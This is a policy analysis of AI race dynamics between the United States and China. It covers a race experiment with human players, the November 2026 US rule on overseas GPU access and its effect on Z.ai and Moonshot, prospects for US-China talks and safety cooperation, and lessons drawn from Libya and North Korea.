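### How people behave when they fall behind

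Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 172 pairs of people play a similar game. In each round, a player chose safe development, which advanced one step, or unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice increased the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

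The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict their choices either. The opponent's behaviour mattered more. In the fullest statistical models, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round.

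The evidence about falling behind, which is the finding in the title, is weaker. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, but the effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest models and not significant in the other. The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

If the findings hold for companies, excluding a developer could make it more reckless while letting the leader relax. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, which is plausible, but their experiment did not test this because every pair faced the same pressure. The experiment also could not show what happens when a laggard is too far behind to win, which is the situation American chip controls aim to create.

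### The November 2026 rule on overseas computing

The United States already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department introduced a rule that its export control bureau said was meant to stop companies from getting around the ban through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

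Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the main provisions:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo.
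- Data centres that work together as a single network count as one.
- Data centres already providing this much power to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States.

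The threshold for "significant" computing power equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). That is small for a frontier developer. On 750 comparable chips, DeepSeek would have needed about five months for the final training of V3, which it released in 2024. A company could rent smaller clusters from several unconnected data centres, but if it linked them to train one large model, they would probably count as a single cluster.

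The rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not on how the company tests its models or whether it distils other companies' models. It is therefore close to the case where q equals r, and it should be judged mainly on how much it slows Chinese developers and on the drawbacks of slowing them.

### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Early reports suggest that Chinese developers have slowed down. 陳 (2026), in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, summarises a Reuters report of 26 November based on unnamed insiders. Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. It still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

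Moonshot rents computing power for training and prefers foreign suppliers. It has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing K3, according to a report in The Information cited by KIberblick. Without overseas computing, the company reportedly expects a gap of a year or more before K4, delaying it until about the middle of 2027.

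The rule cannot have caused much of Z.ai's delay so far, because it took effect only on 19 November. One insider attributed the delay partly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures against distillation. If that is right, Z.ai had been relying on distillation, as the September advisory alleged. Unlike the chip rule, the blocking of accounts is something a company can avoid by no longer distilling models without permission. Moonshot's longer delay is a forecast, and the company might avoid it if it finds other computing power.

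Both companies are already adapting. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model of about 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. Moonshot reportedly has rented more computing power in Europe, plans to discuss training on Chinese chips, and has switched to distilling Google's and Meta's models. But 陳 also reports that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

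Turning to Europe would only partly avoid the restrictions, because the threshold of 750 H100s applies there too. Distilling Google's and Meta's models may work for longer, unless those companies block it, as Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to do. Meta has released some models for free that anyone can run on their own computers, where Meta cannot monitor their use.

### What the lost time is worth

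Better methods gradually make up for a shortage of chips. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling about threefold each year, and an excluded company can use the improvements, cutting its computing power by a factor of k would delay it by roughly:

ln k / ln 3 years

A company that lost two-thirds of its computing power would reach a given ability about a year later, and one that lost 90% about two years later. These estimates are rough because some methods work only on large clusters, but they suggest that exclusion can delay a dangerous model without preventing it.

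The delay is much more useful if others use it to improve safeguards, build defences against AI-assisted attacks or reach an agreement than if they use it to go faster. Abiri describes a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. Congress did not enact the ban, but combining such a law with the chip controls could have slowed a careless foreign developer while removing rules for American ones.

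Exclusion also gives Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. Insiders told Reuters that domestic computing power could not yet fill the gap for Moonshot, and MIRI says that China's attempts to copy each part of the chip supply chain are progressing slowly. In the short term, switching to Chinese chips probably recovers only part of the lost speed. Over time, however, every large order that moves from Nvidia to a Chinese manufacturer helps pay for better Chinese chips. American officials would also lose their influence over any company that no longer needed Nvidia.

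China could also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the September advisory, even though the advisory imposed no penalty, and the November rule takes away something valuable.

Exclusion also harms other countries. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report that 陳 cites. A Malaysian company now needs a licence for chips that an American company can import into Malaysia without one. Brazil signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July. Governments that find American chips harder to buy will have more reason to accept Chinese ones, or to ignore American warnings about Chinese developers.

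The United States has evidence for its worries about these countries. American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Chinese companies may therefore have benefited from the gap for at least two years before the rule closed it. Some senators want to go further by tracking AI chips and compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

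On balance, the rule will probably slow the largest Chinese training projects for a year or two. That is a benefit if those projects are more dangerous than the American ones they compete with. The rule will probably have little effect on models that people can already download, or on smaller models trained for hacking.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Armstrong and colleagues thought governments could reduce hostility by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and that teams that coordinate might agree to take more precautions than any would choose alone. China and the United States have made only a modest start. In September 2026 they agreed to discuss AI and set up a communication channel, but the agreement contained no limits on development.

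The November rule has not ended these contacts. It came out the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year. But the rule and the talks interfered with each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reports. BIS also made the unusual announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed BIS to issue it.

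Officials could bargain with access to chips, for instance by offering to relax the rule if Chinese developers accepted outside safety tests. This would work only if officials were prepared to relax it, because China would gain nothing by agreeing if they intended to keep Chinese companies behind regardless.

There is also less precedent for a deal than comparisons with nuclear weapons suggest. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) reviewed earlier attempts to control powerful military technologies. It found strong precedent for only one multilateral approach, stopping a technology from spreading to more countries while agreeing on norms for its use. It found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Nuclear inspectors mostly examine regional powers, and great powers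 have not accepted equally intrusive inspections.

Their findings suggest that the United States and China could more easily keep advanced AI from smaller states than restrain each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that AI would be harder to contain than nuclear technology, because ordinary people use it and can carry it on ordinary devices. A state may also refuse to list its cyberweapons for inspectors because a known weapon loses much of its value.

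### Safety work across the divide

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but the international network of government AI safety institutes has not included Chinese institutions. The Chinese company Z.ai has also gained little by taking part in safety work.

Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025. DeepSeek, which had not signed, was not among the companies added that March. Officials listed Z.ai for a separate reason, its alleged military research. But a Chinese manager comparing the two companies would have little reason to think that cooperating on safety protects a developer from exclusion.

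American companies share more with one another. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in advanced models. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists shared safety benchmarks and joint attempts to break models' safeguards among the ways to avoid an arms race. OpenAI and Anthropic remained fierce competitors, so companies can do some of this work without much trust in each other.

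The effect of sharing information on safety depends on what companies share. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two completely hostile teams with μ = 1 have a 50% chance of disaster if neither knows who is ahead, and 67% if both know. When both know, a leader who sees that the race is close is tempted to cut safety. Sharing details of a new way to break safeguards would help every developer protect its models without revealing who was ahead. Sharing test scores for unreleased models would reveal who was ahead, though outsiders may need the scores to tell whether a developer has crossed a danger threshold. An independent evaluator could see the scores without passing them to competitors.

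If American companies exclude Chinese developers from this exchange and then find a flaw that affects most models, Chinese models will keep the flaw, and anyone in the world can download many of those models. Sharing a fix for a safety flaw helps a competitor much less than selling it chips.

### Libya, North Korea and the way back

Libya and North Korea were both on Anthony Lake's 1994 list of states that the United States had to contain. Libya later gave up its nuclear programme, while North Korea built a bomb.

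The United Nations imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 to make it hand over two men accused of the Lockerbie bombing, which had killed 270 people. Libya surrendered them in April 1999, and the UN suspended the sanctions at once. It lifted them in September 2003, after Libya had accepted responsibility and agreed to compensate the victims' families. That December, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States ended most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of terrorism sponsors in 2006.

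For a time, North Korea also had a way to end its exclusion. In 1994 it agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. By then the reactors were years behind schedule, and President Bush had put the country in his "axis of evil". North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The severe sanctions that followed, which MIRI stresses, came too late to prevent the first test and did not prevent later ones.

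The sanctions on Libya named specific steps, and other governments responded when Libya took them. But Libya also had more reason to settle than North Korea did. It depended on selling oil, its nuclear programme was far from producing a weapon, and the invasion of Iraq had just shown what the United States might do. North Korea had less trade to lose, China next door to keep its economy going, and enough artillery near Seoul to make attacking the North very dangerous. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot show how much the offer of a way back contributed to Libya's decision.

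China's AI companies are in a much stronger position than either country was. They have a large domestic market, government support and a domestic chip industry, though that industry is still behind, so exclusion is unlikely to make them give up. MIRI warns of a worse outcome under its own proposed treaty, in which a state rushes to build superintelligence because it thinks it can finish before others stop it. If the others doubt they can stop it, they may abandon the treaty and join the race.

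Chinese developers would have a reason to choose caution if it could restore their access to chips. The November rule requires a licence instead of banning the trade, so the Commerce Department could grant licences to developers that let outsiders test their models, fix serious weaknesses and stop distilling without permission. It could withdraw the licence from any that cheated. In the worked example, this would make q larger than r, and the threat of losing chips could then deter carelessness. American officials would have to accept that some careful Chinese companies would become stronger competitors.

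Those companies would also have to believe that the offer would last. In 2011, less than eight years after Libya's bargain, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, who was killed. North Korea's government called the bargain a way of disarming a country before attacking it, and has cited Libya ever since as a reason to keep its weapons. American chip policy has also shifted. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China and began to judge each application separately, according to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Ten months later it restricted the renting of similar chips abroad. A Chinese developer that accepted expensive safety tests in return for a licence would have little assurance that the licence would stay valid under the next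 rule.
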